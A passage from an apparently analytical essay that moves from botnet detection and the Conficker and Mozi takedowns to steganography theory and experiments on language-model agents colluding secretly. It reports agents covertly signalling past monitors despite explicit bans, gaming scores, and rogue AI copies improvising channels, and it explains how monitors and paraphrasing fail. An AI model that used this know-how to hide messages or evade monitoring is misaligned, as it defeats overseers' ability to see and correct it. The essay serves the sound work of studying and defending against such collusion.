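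These results are good but less conclusive than they look. Three of the recordings, containing 354 of the 374 bots, lacked some or all of the attacks that BotMiner needs for its second record. For one recording, the researchers assumed that a monitor would have noticed the scanning. For the two peer-to-peer botnets, they relied on separate runs of the same malware, in which the spam or scanning was easy to see.

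A low false-positive rate can also be misleading when few machines are infected. On the day used for the test, BotMiner flagged two uninfected machines out of 638, or 0.3%. When the botnet had only four members, a third of the flagged machines were therefore uninfected. An administrator can check six machines by hand, but at the same rate, a network of a million uninfected machines would produce about 3,000 false alarms a day.

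### What traffic analysis misses

Encryption does not defeat these methods. It would weaken BotSniffer's comparison of texts but not its comparison of activities. *CoCoSpot*, by Dietrich, Rossow and Pohlmann, recognises command channels partly from the sequence of message lengths, which can remain characteristic when the contents are unreadable.

Botnets are harder to detect when they use ordinary web services. To save work, BotMiner ignores traffic to the 100 most popular websites in the United States and the 100 most popular in the world, on the grounds that they are unlikely to be command servers. It would therefore miss bots fetching commands that a botmaster had managed to place on one of those sites. Gu and colleagues reply that a defender can turn this filter off, at some loss of efficiency, and that the site may only direct the bots to a second address, which the defender can still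 see. If the popular site carries the commands themselves, however, contact with it is weak evidence that a machine is infected, because everyone in the building may have a reason to visit it.

They also concede that random variation in traffic, imitation of normal users and covert channels limit every detector that relies on traffic, including theirs. They answer that hiding makes bots less useful to the botmaster. A bot that sends one spam message a day may escape notice, but it doesn't achieve much. If bots wait days before acting on a command, the botmaster can't direct them promptly, and owners may have switched off some of the infected computers by then.

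This fits Shapiro's result that security and control can trade off even without disagreement. But the two botnet papers argue for this tradeoff from how botnets work and don't measure how much control botmasters lose by going slowly. A botmaster who needs only one well-timed command a month may lose very little.

### Conficker and the race for its meeting points

The Conficker worm appeared on 21 November 2008 and infected Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed four weeks earlier, but many owners had not installed the fix. Every day the worm's first version computed a list of 250 website names, and every three hours it tried to contact those sites for new instructions. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 of the people who fought the worm, describes what happened next.

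Several researchers worked out the formula fairly easily. They could then list the meeting points for any future day and register those domain names before the worm's author did. They pointed the names at a sinkhole, a server that records who contacts it and gives no orders, so each infected computer that looked for its botmaster contacted the defenders' server instead.

Keeping this up was difficult because the author needed only one name on one day, while the defenders needed all 250 every day, or about 91,000 a year. The security company FireEye had tried the same thing against the spam botnet Srizbi in late 2008, but after about two weeks it could no longer afford to continue, and the botmasters regained control. For Conficker, the defenders persuaded ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system, to waive its registration fees, which nobody had asked it to do before.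 Companies, researchers and the organisations that run endings such as .com and .cn formed the Conficker Working Group. By the time the group went public on 12 February 2009, it had registered every name for the next ten days.

Four days later, researchers identified a new version that could receive updates without contacting any listed name. Another followed within weeks. It computed 50,000 names a day across more than 100 endings, most of which belonged to individual countries. Each machine tried only 500 of them, so if defenders missed one name, a given machine had a 1% chance of trying it that day. In a botnet of a million machines, about 10,000 would still try it. This version also had a peer-to-peer channel, through which machines that had received an update could pass it on.

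The defenders had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to cooperate before this version began contacting its domain names on 1 April. The work strained their organisation. By late March the mailing list had at least 300 people on it, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. Partly for this reason, the group split into smaller subgroups. The defenders also mistakenly left one name unregistered on 10 March and another on 17 March, which allowed more machines to upgrade to the new version. Nearly a million machines upgraded in all.

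The defenders had blocked every name by 1 April, and nothing happened that day. About a week later, the author delivered an update through the peer-to-peer channel, which the defenders could not close by registering names. The update installed a program that frightened people into paying for fake antivirus software, and was set to remove itself on 3 May.

Most of the infected machines still had the older versions, which lacked this peer-to-peer channel and remained cut off. Members of the group regard that as their greatest success, but they were judging their own work, and nobody knows what the author intended to do with the network. The Rendon Group says the author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest". The blocking denied the author an easy way to command millions of machines, but it is unclear whether it could have stopped someone more determined.

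### Why finding the machines did not clean them

A year after the worm appeared, machines with the older versions were contacting the sinkholes from about six million internet addresses. The Rendon Group puts the number of computers behind them at between five and thirteen million. The range is so wide because a whole office can share one address, and a home computer may have several over time. Even so, defenders knew how the infected machines communicated, where they would try to connect the following month and roughly how many there were.

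The defenders could do much less about the machines themselves. The botnet's author had used encryption so that nobody could take it over just by registering one of its names, which meant the defenders could receive the bots' calls but not order them to shut down. The computers also belonged to strangers, on many different networks. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's materials, reports more than 12,000 separate networks with infected addresses each day, each with its own operator to persuade.

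Microsoft released a tool in January 2009 that removed early versions of Conficker, but it didn't reach people who never updated their computers, including many with counterfeit copies of Windows. Conficker used little computing power, so owners had few reasons to suspect an infection. Later versions blocked access to the websites of antivirus companies. Plugging in a USB stick that still carried the worm could also reinfect a cleaned computer.

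The defenders' success may have weakened the case for a clean-up. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years later, even though the attackers had abandoned the network. It suggests that some internet providers did not consider a neutralised botnet enough of a threat to act on. But a computer left uncleaned for years is open to other malware, and The Register (2015) reported that about 284,000 of the machines also carried GameOver Zeus, another botnet's program. It also reported the researchers' disappointment at finding no evidence that the leading national clean-up programmes had made a difference. Nearly seven years after the worm first appeared, DomainTools still routinely saw more than 700,000 infected addresses calling in.

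Detecting a botnet, isolating it and removing it are therefore separate tasks. The Working Group detected Conficker thoroughly, isolated most of it and removed little of it. Detection required a captured copy of the program, isolation required control over domain names, and removal required access to millions of other people's computers.

### A botnet that outlived its shutdown command

The peer-to-peer botnet Mozi shows that even a working shutdown command may not be enough to eliminate a botnet. Mozi appeared in 2019 and infected home routers, video recorders and similar devices. In late 2023 someone, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, used Mozi's update system to send out a program that replaced the malware and stopped its network activity. Many observers called this a complete takedown.

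Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, spent ten months measuring what remained of the Mozi botnet, with data running into late 2025. Mozi bots give their lists of neighbours to anyone who asks using the right protocol, so the researchers went from bot to bot collecting them. They also monitored blocks of internet addresses for attempts to spread the infection. They found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day, close to what earlier studies had measured in 2019 and 2022. The comparison is rough because the count depends on how much of the internet the researchers can watch, and because several devices can share an address.

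The typical bot disappeared from view after about ten hours. The population persists because each bot carries a copy of the malware and keeps infecting vulnerable devices, so the network replaces its losses without anyone directing it. A small core helps keep the network connected. Only 83 bots, or 0.02% of the network, were active the whole time the researchers were collecting the lists, and 71% of the other bots had at least one of those 83 on their lists. The 83 would be the obvious first targets for anyone trying to break up the network, although the researchers did not try this.

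Mohammed and colleagues could read the commands too. Five sets of instructions were circulating, and no new ones appeared. The two most common were orders to report to a website whose name is still registered but which appears to be offline. The researchers warn that the botmasters could revive the network, though they saw no sign of anyone doing so. This is an odd result for a defender, because the network is about as large as before even though anyone can observe the channel and read the instructions, and the list of members updates itself.

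### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Machines infected with Conficker kept contacting domain names years after defenders had taken them over, and Mozi's bots still report to a site that doesn't answer. A bot can't tell that something is wrong. It has only the channels its author gave it, and if they all fail, it repeats its last instructions or does nothing. An AI instance that can use software tools could notice that replies had stopped, look for another service to reach the other instances, and consider whether a reply really came from them.

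This makes the defenders' best tactic against Conficker much less reliable. They could compute the meeting points exactly because the worm contained a formula for them, but an instance improvising a new channel follows no such formula. A developer who has the weights could put the same model in the same situation many times and see where it looks, but that would give a set of likely places, not a complete list. The other copies would also have to guess which channel the first copy had chosen, and each wrong guess would be another failed contact that somebody could notice.

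BotSniffer and BotMiner also depend on bots doing the same things together. Gu and colleagues define a botnet as a coordinated group. They exclude the case where the botmaster gives each bot a different task through a different channel, because they treat such bots as unrelated infections. AI instances could divide a plan so that one writes code, another rents a server and a third waits for several days, and their suspicious acts would then have little in common. They might still have to read the same instructions, so defenders could try grouping them by whom they contact instead of by what they do.

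The larger difference is that isolation may limit AI instances less than it limits bots. A bot running an older version of Conficker was still a security risk when it could not reach its author, but the author could no longer direct it at a new target. An AI instance that loses contact may keep working on its part of the plan and make reasonable decisions about problems the plan didn't cover. The copies working with Copy 212 would be worse off without the news about the password, but some might discover the problem themselves and find a way around it.

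## The prisoners' problem: how much can be hidden before a watcher can tell

BotSniffer and BotMiner flag machines that contact the same places and then act alike. This is little help when the parties are supposed to communicate, such as two companies' AI agents negotiating a contract. The defender then has to look for messages hidden inside the permitted ones.

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described this situation in 1983 as the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices, whom later papers call Alice and Bob, are in separate cells and want to plan an escape. A warden lets them write to each other but reads every letter, and he will end the correspondence if he finds any sign of a hidden message. He allows the letters because he hopes to pass off a forged one as genuine. The prisoners accept these conditions because they can't coordinate an escape without writing, but they insist on being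 able to check who wrote each letter.

### How different guilty letters look

*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats the warden's task as choosing between two explanations of the letters, that Alice is writing ordinary letters or that she is hiding something in them. Every possible letter has some probability under each explanation, and the warden's task gets easier the more the two sets of probabilities differ.

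Cachin measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy. Take a letter that Alice might innocently write, work out how many times likelier it is if she is innocent than if she is hiding something, and take the logarithm of that ratio. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over all her innocent letters, counting each letter as often as she would write it. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that an innocent Alice writes letter *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the probability that she writes it when she is hiding something, then

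*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) ln [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

where the sum runs over all possible letters. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. (Cachin uses logarithms to base 2, which give bits.)

Suppose Alice's letters with hidden messages differ from her innocent ones only in how often they mention the weather. She mentions it in 50% of the innocent letters and 60% of those with hidden messages. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02 nats per letter. It would be zero if the two rates were equal.

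The divergence can also be infinite. In one of Cachin's toy examples, every innocent text has a certain property that no text with a hidden message has, so the warden can identify every text that hides a message, even though the two kinds are nearly identical.

The divergence also limits what any detector can achieve. A detector turns letters into a verdict of guilty or innocent. By a standard theorem that Cachin uses, no way of processing the letters can increase the divergence, so the verdicts can't differ more than the letters do. Let *a* be the false-positive rate and *b* the chance of missing a real channel. Then

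*a* ln [*a* / (1 − *b*)] + (1 − *a*) ln [(1 − *a*) / *b*] ≤ *D*

The left side is the divergence between the verdicts on innocent and guilty letters. When *D* is zero, the inequality holds only if *a* equals 1 − *b*, so the warden accuses a guilty Alice exactly as often as an innocent one and could do as well without reading the letters. Cachin calls this perfect security.

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, use a simpler bound that follows from a result called Pinsker's inequality:

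*a* + *b* ≥ 1 − √(*D*/2)

A warden whose false positive rate and miss rate add up to 1 is doing no better than guessing. For example, a warden who never accuses anyone has a false positive rate of 0 and a miss rate of 1, and one who tosses a coin has a rate of 1/2 for each.

### A worked example

Suppose each message adds a divergence of 0.0001 nats, about what Alice would produce by mentioning the weather in 50.7% of her letters instead of 50%. If the messages are independent, their divergences add up, so the total after 100 messages is 0.01. Even the best detector's false-positive and false-negative rates then sum to at least 1 − √0.005, or about 0.93. A warden who accepts a 5% false-positive rate would catch Alice at most about 12% of the time.

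After 5,000 messages, the total divergence is 0.5 nats and the guaranteed minimum for the sum is 0.5. The last column of the table gives a normal approximation of the lowest sum a warden could actually reach in the weather example.

| Messages | Total divergence (nats) | Guaranteed minimum for *a* + *b* | Lowest *a* + *b* in the weather example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
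| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 63,000 | 6.3 | 0 | 0.08 |

From 20,000 messages on, the simple bound no longer guarantees Alice anything. By Stein's lemma, if the warden holds his false-positive rate fixed, his lowest possible chance of missing the channel shrinks in the long run roughly like e^(−*D*), where *D* is the total divergence. At about 63,000 messages, roughly the scale of the traffic on the July 2026 message board, this comes to e^(−6.3), or 0.2%.

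That figure makes detection look somewhat easier than it is, because the lemma gives only the rate at which misses decline over very long sequences. In the weather example, a warden with a 5% false-positive rate would still miss about 3% of channels after 63,000 messages. He would need around 100,000 messages to reduce that to 0.2%.

The warden also has to pool messages from different copies. Suppose 300 copies of a model each send ten messages a day, all with the same slight departure from normal. Together they send 63,000 messages in three weeks. A warden who judges each copy separately would need more than 17 years to collect that many from one copy. So grouping suspects helps against hidden messages as well as against botnets, if the defender knows which suspects to group.

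### What the warden has to know

These calculations assume that the messages are independent and that Alice hides something in every message or in none. Real messages answer earlier ones, which can help Alice, because ten near-identical replies give the warden less evidence than ten unrelated messages would. It can also help the warden, because a conversation has patterns that a hidden message might disturb.

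They also assume that the warden knows exactly how often innocent and guilty letters have each feature. But he may have to estimate the innocent rate from a sample. If he compares Alice's 63,000 letters with 63,000 innocent ones, chance variation in the innocent sample makes the comparison less precise, and he misses about 20% of channels instead of 3%.

Even that assumes the warden knows to count weather remarks. If he had to test 1,000 features, each with a 5% false-positive rate, he would get about 50 false alarms from an innocent correspondence. He could demand stronger evidence for each feature, but then he would need more letters.

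Innocent behaviour also changes with circumstances. Cachin extends his definition to cover outside events, such as a news report or the local weather, and assumes that everybody knows about them. A warden who hadn't heard about a snowstorm might find Alice's sudden interest in snow suspicious. For AI agents, the relevant circumstances are the task and documents each agent has been working on. A developer can look these up, but an outside network operator usually can't.

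None of this weakens the guaranteed minimum, which holds even for a warden who knows everything except the prisoners' secret key. Real detectors will do worse than that minimum, often much worse.

### The square-root law

In the example, Alice hides the same amount in every letter, and eventually the warden notices. If she were more careful, she would hide less in each letter as she sent more of them.

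For small departures from innocent behaviour, the divergence is proportional to the square of the departure. Raising weather remarks from 50% to 60% produces 0.02 nats per letter, while raising them to 50.7%, a departure about a fourteenth as large, produces about 200 times less. The total divergence also grows in proportion to the number of letters, *n*. To hold the total at 0.5 nats, Alice has to shrink her departure in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the number of extra weather remarks grows in proportion to √*n*. She can add about 35 in 5,000 letters and about 354 in 500,000. If the amount she can hide is proportional to these extra remarks, a hundred times as many letters let her hide only ten times as much.

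This is the square-root law. Bash and colleagues prove a version of it for radio, where Alice sends a weak signal and the warden has to distinguish it from background noise. If she and Bob share a long enough secret, she can reliably send a number of bits proportional to √*n* in *n* uses of the channel while keeping the warden as close to guessing as she likes. If the number of bits grows faster than √*n*, either the warden becomes almost certain to detect her or Bob can't decode reliably. The warden can detect her without understanding her code, by measuring the average strength of what he receives and comparing it with the normal strength of the noise.

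For steganography, *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves the law for content in which each element can depend on the one before it. The proof assumes that the sender's changes are independent of each other. Alice can hide slightly more than in radio, on the order of √*n* log *n* bits, because Bob receives her text without noise. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, regards the law as a robust rule of thumb for imperfect systems.

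Under this law, each copy in a group of rogue instances can hide less as the group grows, if the warden pools all their messages. A group that grows from 300 copies to 30,000 can hide ten times as much in total, so each copy can hide only a tenth as much as before. But pooling can also make detection harder. If only one in ten of the pooled copies is hiding messages, the average departure from normal is a tenth of what it would be if all of them were, and the warden needs about a hundred times as many messages to detect it.

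Researchers disagree somewhat about how widely the law applies. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking such results "with a pinch of salt", because other respectable models allow the amount of hidden content to grow in proportion to the traffic. It attributes the difference largely to disagreement over which hiding methods are realistic. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) mentions a model of timing channels in which the parties can maintain a steady covert rate if they have enough secret key.

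### Perfect imitation

The most important exception is perfect imitation. If guilty letters have exactly the same probabilities as innocent ones, they add no divergence, so Alice can hide the same amount in every letter however many she sends. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) accounts for this exception by proving the law for channels on which no mixture of Alice's signals would look to the warden exactly like silence.

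*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that perfect imitation is mathematically possible when each part of the innocent content depends only on a limited stretch of what came before. The amount hidden can approach the content's entropy, or average unpredictability. The paper also proves that some assumptions about the content are unavoidable.

Those assumptions are hard to meet in practice. According to *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, anyone is unlikely ever to build a perfect system for complex material such as digital media, because neither side knows exactly how innocent material varies. A human prisoner has the same problem. He can't calculate how likely he would be to write a particular sentence in an innocent letter, so when he changes a letter to hide something, he can only guess whether the result is still typical of him.

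A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then drawing one at random. Whoever runs the model can therefore see probabilities that a human writer would have to guess. A sender with access to them could in principle hide a message by choosing words in a way that leaves the overall probabilities unchanged. Based on such results, *Secret Collusion*, a post on the Alignment Forum, claims that AI agents can "under certain conditions" establish hidden channels that look innocuous to any passive eavesdropper. An agent also composes its own messages instead of altering someone else's, and *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that a sender with this freedom can break the square-root law.

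This is a good reason to think that language models could come closer to perfect imitation than people can, but it doesn't show that an ordinary instance can. The software that runs the model holds the probabilities and makes the random draws, so an instance that only produces text has no exact record of the probabilities and can't directly control the draws. *A Perfect Collusion Benchmark* therefore proposes to investigate how easily agents can learn to use steganography tools. Inside a developer's systems, the developer controls the software and can see which tools an agent runs. The theoretical results are more worrying for instances that run on their own servers, because they might control both the software and the tools.

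The imitation must also match what the warden regards as innocent. Cachin points out that a perfectly encrypted message looks exactly like random bits, so by his definition it is perfectly secure wherever random bits count as innocent. But no warden would let prisoners send each other random bits. Similarly, a typical model-written poem with a hidden message is suspicious if it comes from an agent whose job is to confirm deliveries.

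### Shared secrets and wardens who rewrite

Most of these results assume that Alice and Bob share a secret that the warden lacks. Without one, a warden who knew their method could decode the letters just as Bob does. The secret can be longer than the message it protects, as it is in the scheme that Bash and colleagues describe. Over radio, Alice and Bob can sometimes manage without a secret if Bob's channel from Alice is better than the warden's.

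In *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, a talk that retells the prisoners' problem for AI, the prisoners exchange a key before they go to jail. Copies of an AI model may never have had a chance to exchange one. They share the same weights, but the developer has those weights too, so they are not secret from the defender who knows the model best. An instance that starts other instances could give them a key, but agents that work for different companies have usually had no earlier contact. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026), in *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange*, claim that two agents run by different organisations could hold a hidden conversation without having shared a key beforehand.

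A shared secret also protects the prisoners from forgeries. A defender who suspects a hidden channel might pose as one of the agents and see how the other responds. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that this test stops working once agents can authenticate their messages, because the defender can't forge one.

The results also assume a passive warden, who reads the letters but delivers them unchanged. An active warden can rewrite them. During the Second World War, American postal censors removed the X's that lovers put in their letters, moved the hands of watches sent by mail, and rephrased telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the recipient wrote back to ask whether father was dead or deceased.

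A warden who can alter messages doesn't need to detect hidden content to block it. He can paraphrase every message, and if the hidden content depends on the exact wording, Bob won't receive it. *A square-root law for active wardens* (2011) finds that when the channel has no secret key, the number of errors the warden must introduce grows no faster than the square root of the text's length. If 100 changes are enough to disrupt a text of 10,000 elements, then about 1,000, or one element in a thousand, are enough for a text of a million. This is particularly relevant to parties who are still trying to agree on a shared key.

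Rewriting can damage honest messages too. A paraphrased status report is usually as good as the original, but agents also send each other program code, prices and file names, where the exact characters matter. Hidden content might also survive a paraphrase if it depends on a message's meaning rather than its wording. If "the delivery slips to Tuesday" is a prearranged signal, the paraphrase "the delivery will now arrive on Tuesday" still conveys it.

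### When a single bit is enough

If the warden can't detect hidden messages, he can try to limit how much information leaks, as Lampson suggested long ago. Perfect imitation of innocent content can hide no more information than the entropy of that content, so he could require agents to fill in forms instead of writing freely. A field with only one acceptable answer can't hide anything, and a field with eight equally likely answers can hide at most three bits.

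Schroeder de Witt argues that limiting how much information leaks may not limit the harm. An ordinary faulty program doesn't select the most damaging part of a customer's data to leak, but agents that reason strategically can choose the fact that matters most, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis. If both agents already know which question is worth answering, the sender needs to transmit only the answer, which may take one bit. He doesn't dispute the mathematical limits on how much information gets through, only the inference that the harm is therefore small.

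He accepts that the inference is safe in some cases, such as when the harm depends on many separate bits or when the agents have no shared idea of which fact would be worth sending. His paper is a conceptual argument without experiments. It is convincing for a yes-or-no secret, but coordinating a long plan involves more than that.

Copy 212 has found that a password no longer works. If the copies agreed beforehand on a signal for "the password has failed", the news takes one bit. If Copy 212 also has a replacement, a random 12-character password made from the 94 printable keyboard characters, sending it takes about 79 bits. If it has discovered something nobody anticipated, it has no prearranged signal and must describe the discovery. Copies of one model may manage with shorter descriptions, but not with a single bit. So the copies can share foreseeable news with little hidden data, but they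 have to hide the most when something surprises them, which is when they most need to coordinate.

### What hiding leaves in view

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) is about agents that escape oversight while interacting normally. The prisoners' problem fits this case well because the warden already knows that Alice and Bob write to each other. In Cachin's model, Alice sends a letter whether or not she has anything to hide, so the fact that she sent one is not evidence against her.

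Rogue instances on separate rented servers may have no ordinary reason to contact each other, in which case contact between them is suspicious however innocent the text looks. Traffic analysis also still works, so the warden might notice a burst of messages when the copies' plan is in trouble.

Careful hiding can even add to this visible traffic. Under the square-root law, a sender hiding ten times as much at the same risk needs about a hundred times as many innocent-looking messages. By the same rough reasoning, Copy 212 would need about 6,000 times as many innocent-looking messages to send the 79-bit replacement password as to send the one-bit warning that the old one had failed.

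## Experiments on secret collusion between language models

The theory of hidden messages limits what any sender can get past a warden, but it doesn't show how close actual language models come to those limits, so researchers have asked models to try. Their experiments measure several different things that are easy to confuse. A model may be able to hide a message when told to, yet never do so unasked. A message may reach the receiver but look suspicious to a monitor. One that gets past the monitor may carry only a single word, which is little help to 300 copies trying to carry out a plan.

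### A secret word and an overseer

Motwani and colleagues define secret collusion as cooperation in which two or more AI agents use steganography to conceal the true nature of their interaction from overseers. They consider an agent whose score combines a main goal, such as increasing the value of a portfolio, with a condition, such as not committing fraud. If colluding helps with the goal and the agent loses points for it only when somebody notices, secret collusion earns a higher score than honest work. Secret collusion can therefore arise without any intention to deceive if the objective is badly specified and the agents have a way to hide what they are doing.

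Their main test, from 2024, is based on the prisoners' problem. One copy of a model had to write a paragraph that passed a secret word to another copy. An overseer, running on the same model, also read the paragraph. The sender and receiver both had a passage from a recent Wikipedia article that was not in the overseer's prompt or training data. A run succeeded if the receiver found the word and the overseer did not.

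| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 26% |

The shared passage may have mattered a lot. Motwani and colleagues also ran an older test from OpenAI in which the overseer had exactly the same information as the receiver, and the average success rate was below 10%. But the two tests differ in other ways, so the difference in success rates doesn't measure how much a shared secret helps.

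The 26% probably overstates how well GPT-4 could hide information. The overseer had to name the secret word, so a paragraph could look very strange and still count as undetected. In the paper's example of a success, a paragraph about a musician repeatedly switches to an unrelated subject. A human monitor might not have found the word but would surely have been suspicious.

In a separate case study, GPT-4 acted as an investment adviser with inside information that it was instructed not to share. It refused to reveal the information until it and the user both knew something that it believed the overseer did not. It then passed the information on in disguise. This is some evidence that GPT-4 was willing to communicate covertly, but the researchers had supplied the material for a code, and the receiver was a human.

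Motwani and colleagues discuss many countermeasures, mostly in theory. A developer could penalise agents caught hiding messages, instruct them to be transparent, restrict their tools, or remove texts about steganography from their training data. They argue that retraining a model until it stops hiding messages is generally intractable if the defender doesn't know what background knowledge the agents share. They also don't expect paraphrasing to close every hidden channel. They still thought monitoring and ordinary security would probably contain the models of the time.

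### Collusion from reward alone

Most of these agents had instructions to hide something. *Hidden in Plain Text*, a 2024 paper by Yohan Mathew and colleagues, examined whether rewards could produce the same behaviour. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening in models whose weights stayed fixed. Separate learner models read batches of labelled results and rewrote the acting agents' instructions, and collusion emerged because it was useful. Mathew's group also produced collusion by training the weights directly.

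Dineen and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that hidden signals can survive paraphrasing when the agents have optimised against it. So a test on agents that have never encountered paraphrasing may overstate how well this defence works.

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) reports that when Mathew's group told models to hide a message, they got only up to about 4.6 bits through, enough to pick one item from a list of 24. When OpenAI's o1 model colluded, it tended to drop hints in readable language rather than use steganography proper. Karpov also mentions an earlier study of his own in which reward pressure failed to produce coded messages in a small Llama model.

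*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, a 2025 paper by Artur Zolkowski and colleagues, tested models that had been told to hide information. According to Karpov, it found evidence that they could pass short messages past a monitor, but less evidence that they could do hidden reasoning, which means working out a problem inside text that appears to be about something else. In a simple maze task, the evidence was against hidden reasoning. Copies of a model that can pass hidden messages but can't reason this way have to plan elsewhere, and if they run inside a developer's systems, that planning may be in a transcript the developer keeps.

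### Newer models, following instructions

Karpov asked 34 models to hide a sequence of digits in their answers to everyday questions, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast. He gave the models the encoding rule and used a program, rather than a second model, to decode the answers. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, hid four digits without a mistake in 54% of attempts, and eight digits also in 54%. With 16 or more digits, almost no attempt by any model was fully correct.

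Opus 4.5 did better when each number in the sequence was a single digit, and got all eight right every time. Karpov's sequences moved in equal steps, like 1 to 8, and only six sequences of eight single digits do that, counting those that run downwards. The model still had to hide each digit correctly, but a receiver who knew about the equal steps would have learned less than three bits, compared with about 27 bits from eight random digits.

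A monitor running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the questions and answers but not the rule. It missed more than 88% of the answers in every group for the three models that Karpov analysed this way, and about 99% of Opus 4.5's single-digit answers.

Models still failed at hidden reasoning. Karpov asked five models to solve a problem inside the hidden text while visibly answering something else. They never succeeded in most combinations of model and problem type, and succeeded at most 11% of the time in the rest. They generally did at least as well when they printed 400 full stops and then gave the answer openly.

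Some low scores reflect refusal rather than inability. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in an early screening test and returned empty answers, so Karpov left it out of the reasoning tests. GPT-5.2 often refused too, although in 6 of 644 trials it announced a refusal and then partly complied.

*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) used a harder message, a phrase of one to four words and up to 20 characters. A second copy of the same model, which knew the rule but not the phrase, had to recover it. Each of three models made 2,400 attempts. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered the phrase in 2,140 of them (89%), Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1,411 (59%) and GPT-5.4 mini in 1,270 (53%).

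These scores are much higher than GPT-4's in 2024, but the tests are too different to compare. Tailor and colleagues supplied the rule and counted a recovered phrase as a success even if a monitor would have noticed it. Their models could also reason privately before answering, an ability Karpov had switched off where he could. A developer who reads that reasoning might find the hidden phrase spelled out in it.

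The result for Gemini also needs qualifying, because the model seems to decode part of the hidden phrase and guess the rest. When the researchers changed one character of the phrase in 58 of its texts, Gemini returned the old phrase 44 times and the changed one only four times. When they replaced the whole phrase, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. Guessing works for ordinary English but would work poorly for a password, which has no likely completion.

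### Learning a private code despite a ban

Dineen and colleagues tested whether agents would invent a code themselves, with no outside learner rewriting their instructions. In their simulated security incident, one agent knew which of four network connections was malicious. Its instructions were to keep this confidential and write only a summary of a public report. A second agent read the summary and chose a connection to block. A monitor saw the report and each summary, and was instructed to stop any disclosure, including coded messages.

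The two agents nonetheless scored a point whenever the second blocked the right connection. After each round, both learned whether they had scored, and the first agent also saw which connection the second had blocked.

With pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the receiver at first chose correctly about 25% of the time, which is chance. After 60 rounds it chose correctly 98.8% of the time, averaged over ten games, and the monitor approved all the final summaries. To check that the wording carried the information, the researchers swapped in a summary written for a different connection, and the receiver blocked that connection instead in all 160 tests. A receiver without the history of earlier rounds chose correctly 26% of the time.

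This is the clearest case so far of hidden signalling that nobody asked for. The agents were explicitly forbidden to signal secretly, and they had no prearranged code and no open channel in which to agree on one. But they had a strong incentive, because they couldn't score reliably any other way. The experiment doesn't show that agents would signal secretly when their task gives them no reason to.

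The ability also differed sharply between models. With Sol as the receiver throughout, GPT-5.6 Terra reached 96% as the sender and GPT-5.6 Luna stayed near chance. Claude Opus 5 got information through in three out of ten games, and the monitor rejected 90% of Claude Sonnet 5's final messages.

Paraphrasing was only partly effective as a defence. When a separate agent rewrote the final summaries, Sol's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. But three new pairs that had a paraphraser from the first round still learned to communicate, and finished with accuracies of 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%. Some of the rewrites also altered facts.

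The monitor judged each message with no memory of previous ones, which made its task much harder. In a simpler version of the game, the researchers matched messages from the end of play with the true secrets. They could then decode fourth-round messages better than the receiver had at the time. A developer who keeps both the messages and the secrets might be able to do the same, at least afterwards.

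### Offering agents a secret channel

Inventing a code is hard, so a lack of hidden messages may reflect inability more than unwillingness. Two studies from 2026 removed this difficulty by giving agents a private way to collude.

*Colosseum* (2026) gave two agents in a cooperative task a secret channel. The pair gained an advantage in 58% of the models tested under ordinary instructions, and in 79% when told to maximise their combined reward. Judge models flagged collusion in 11% of models under ordinary instructions and 79% under the reward instructions. The paper concludes that unprompted collusion is better hidden. But it counts any advantage above zero, which noise alone might produce in about half of the models, so the judges may have flagged so few under ordinary instructions because little collusion occurred.

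*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic would accept collusion tools. For one tool, all four models accepted every neutrally worded offer when nothing suggested that anyone was watching. The two OpenAI models accepted both neutrally worded tools whatever the prompt said about observation, while Claude Opus 5's answers varied. This suggests that telling models they are being watched does not reliably deter them. Still, accepting a tool is a much smaller step than using it to carry out a plan.

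### Finding a partner and agreeing on a code

*Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents with access to software tools can also set up their own hidden channels, and that monitors reading the text don't detect them. Its authors think the main remaining barrier is that agents acting independently have to arrive at compatible schemes and keys.

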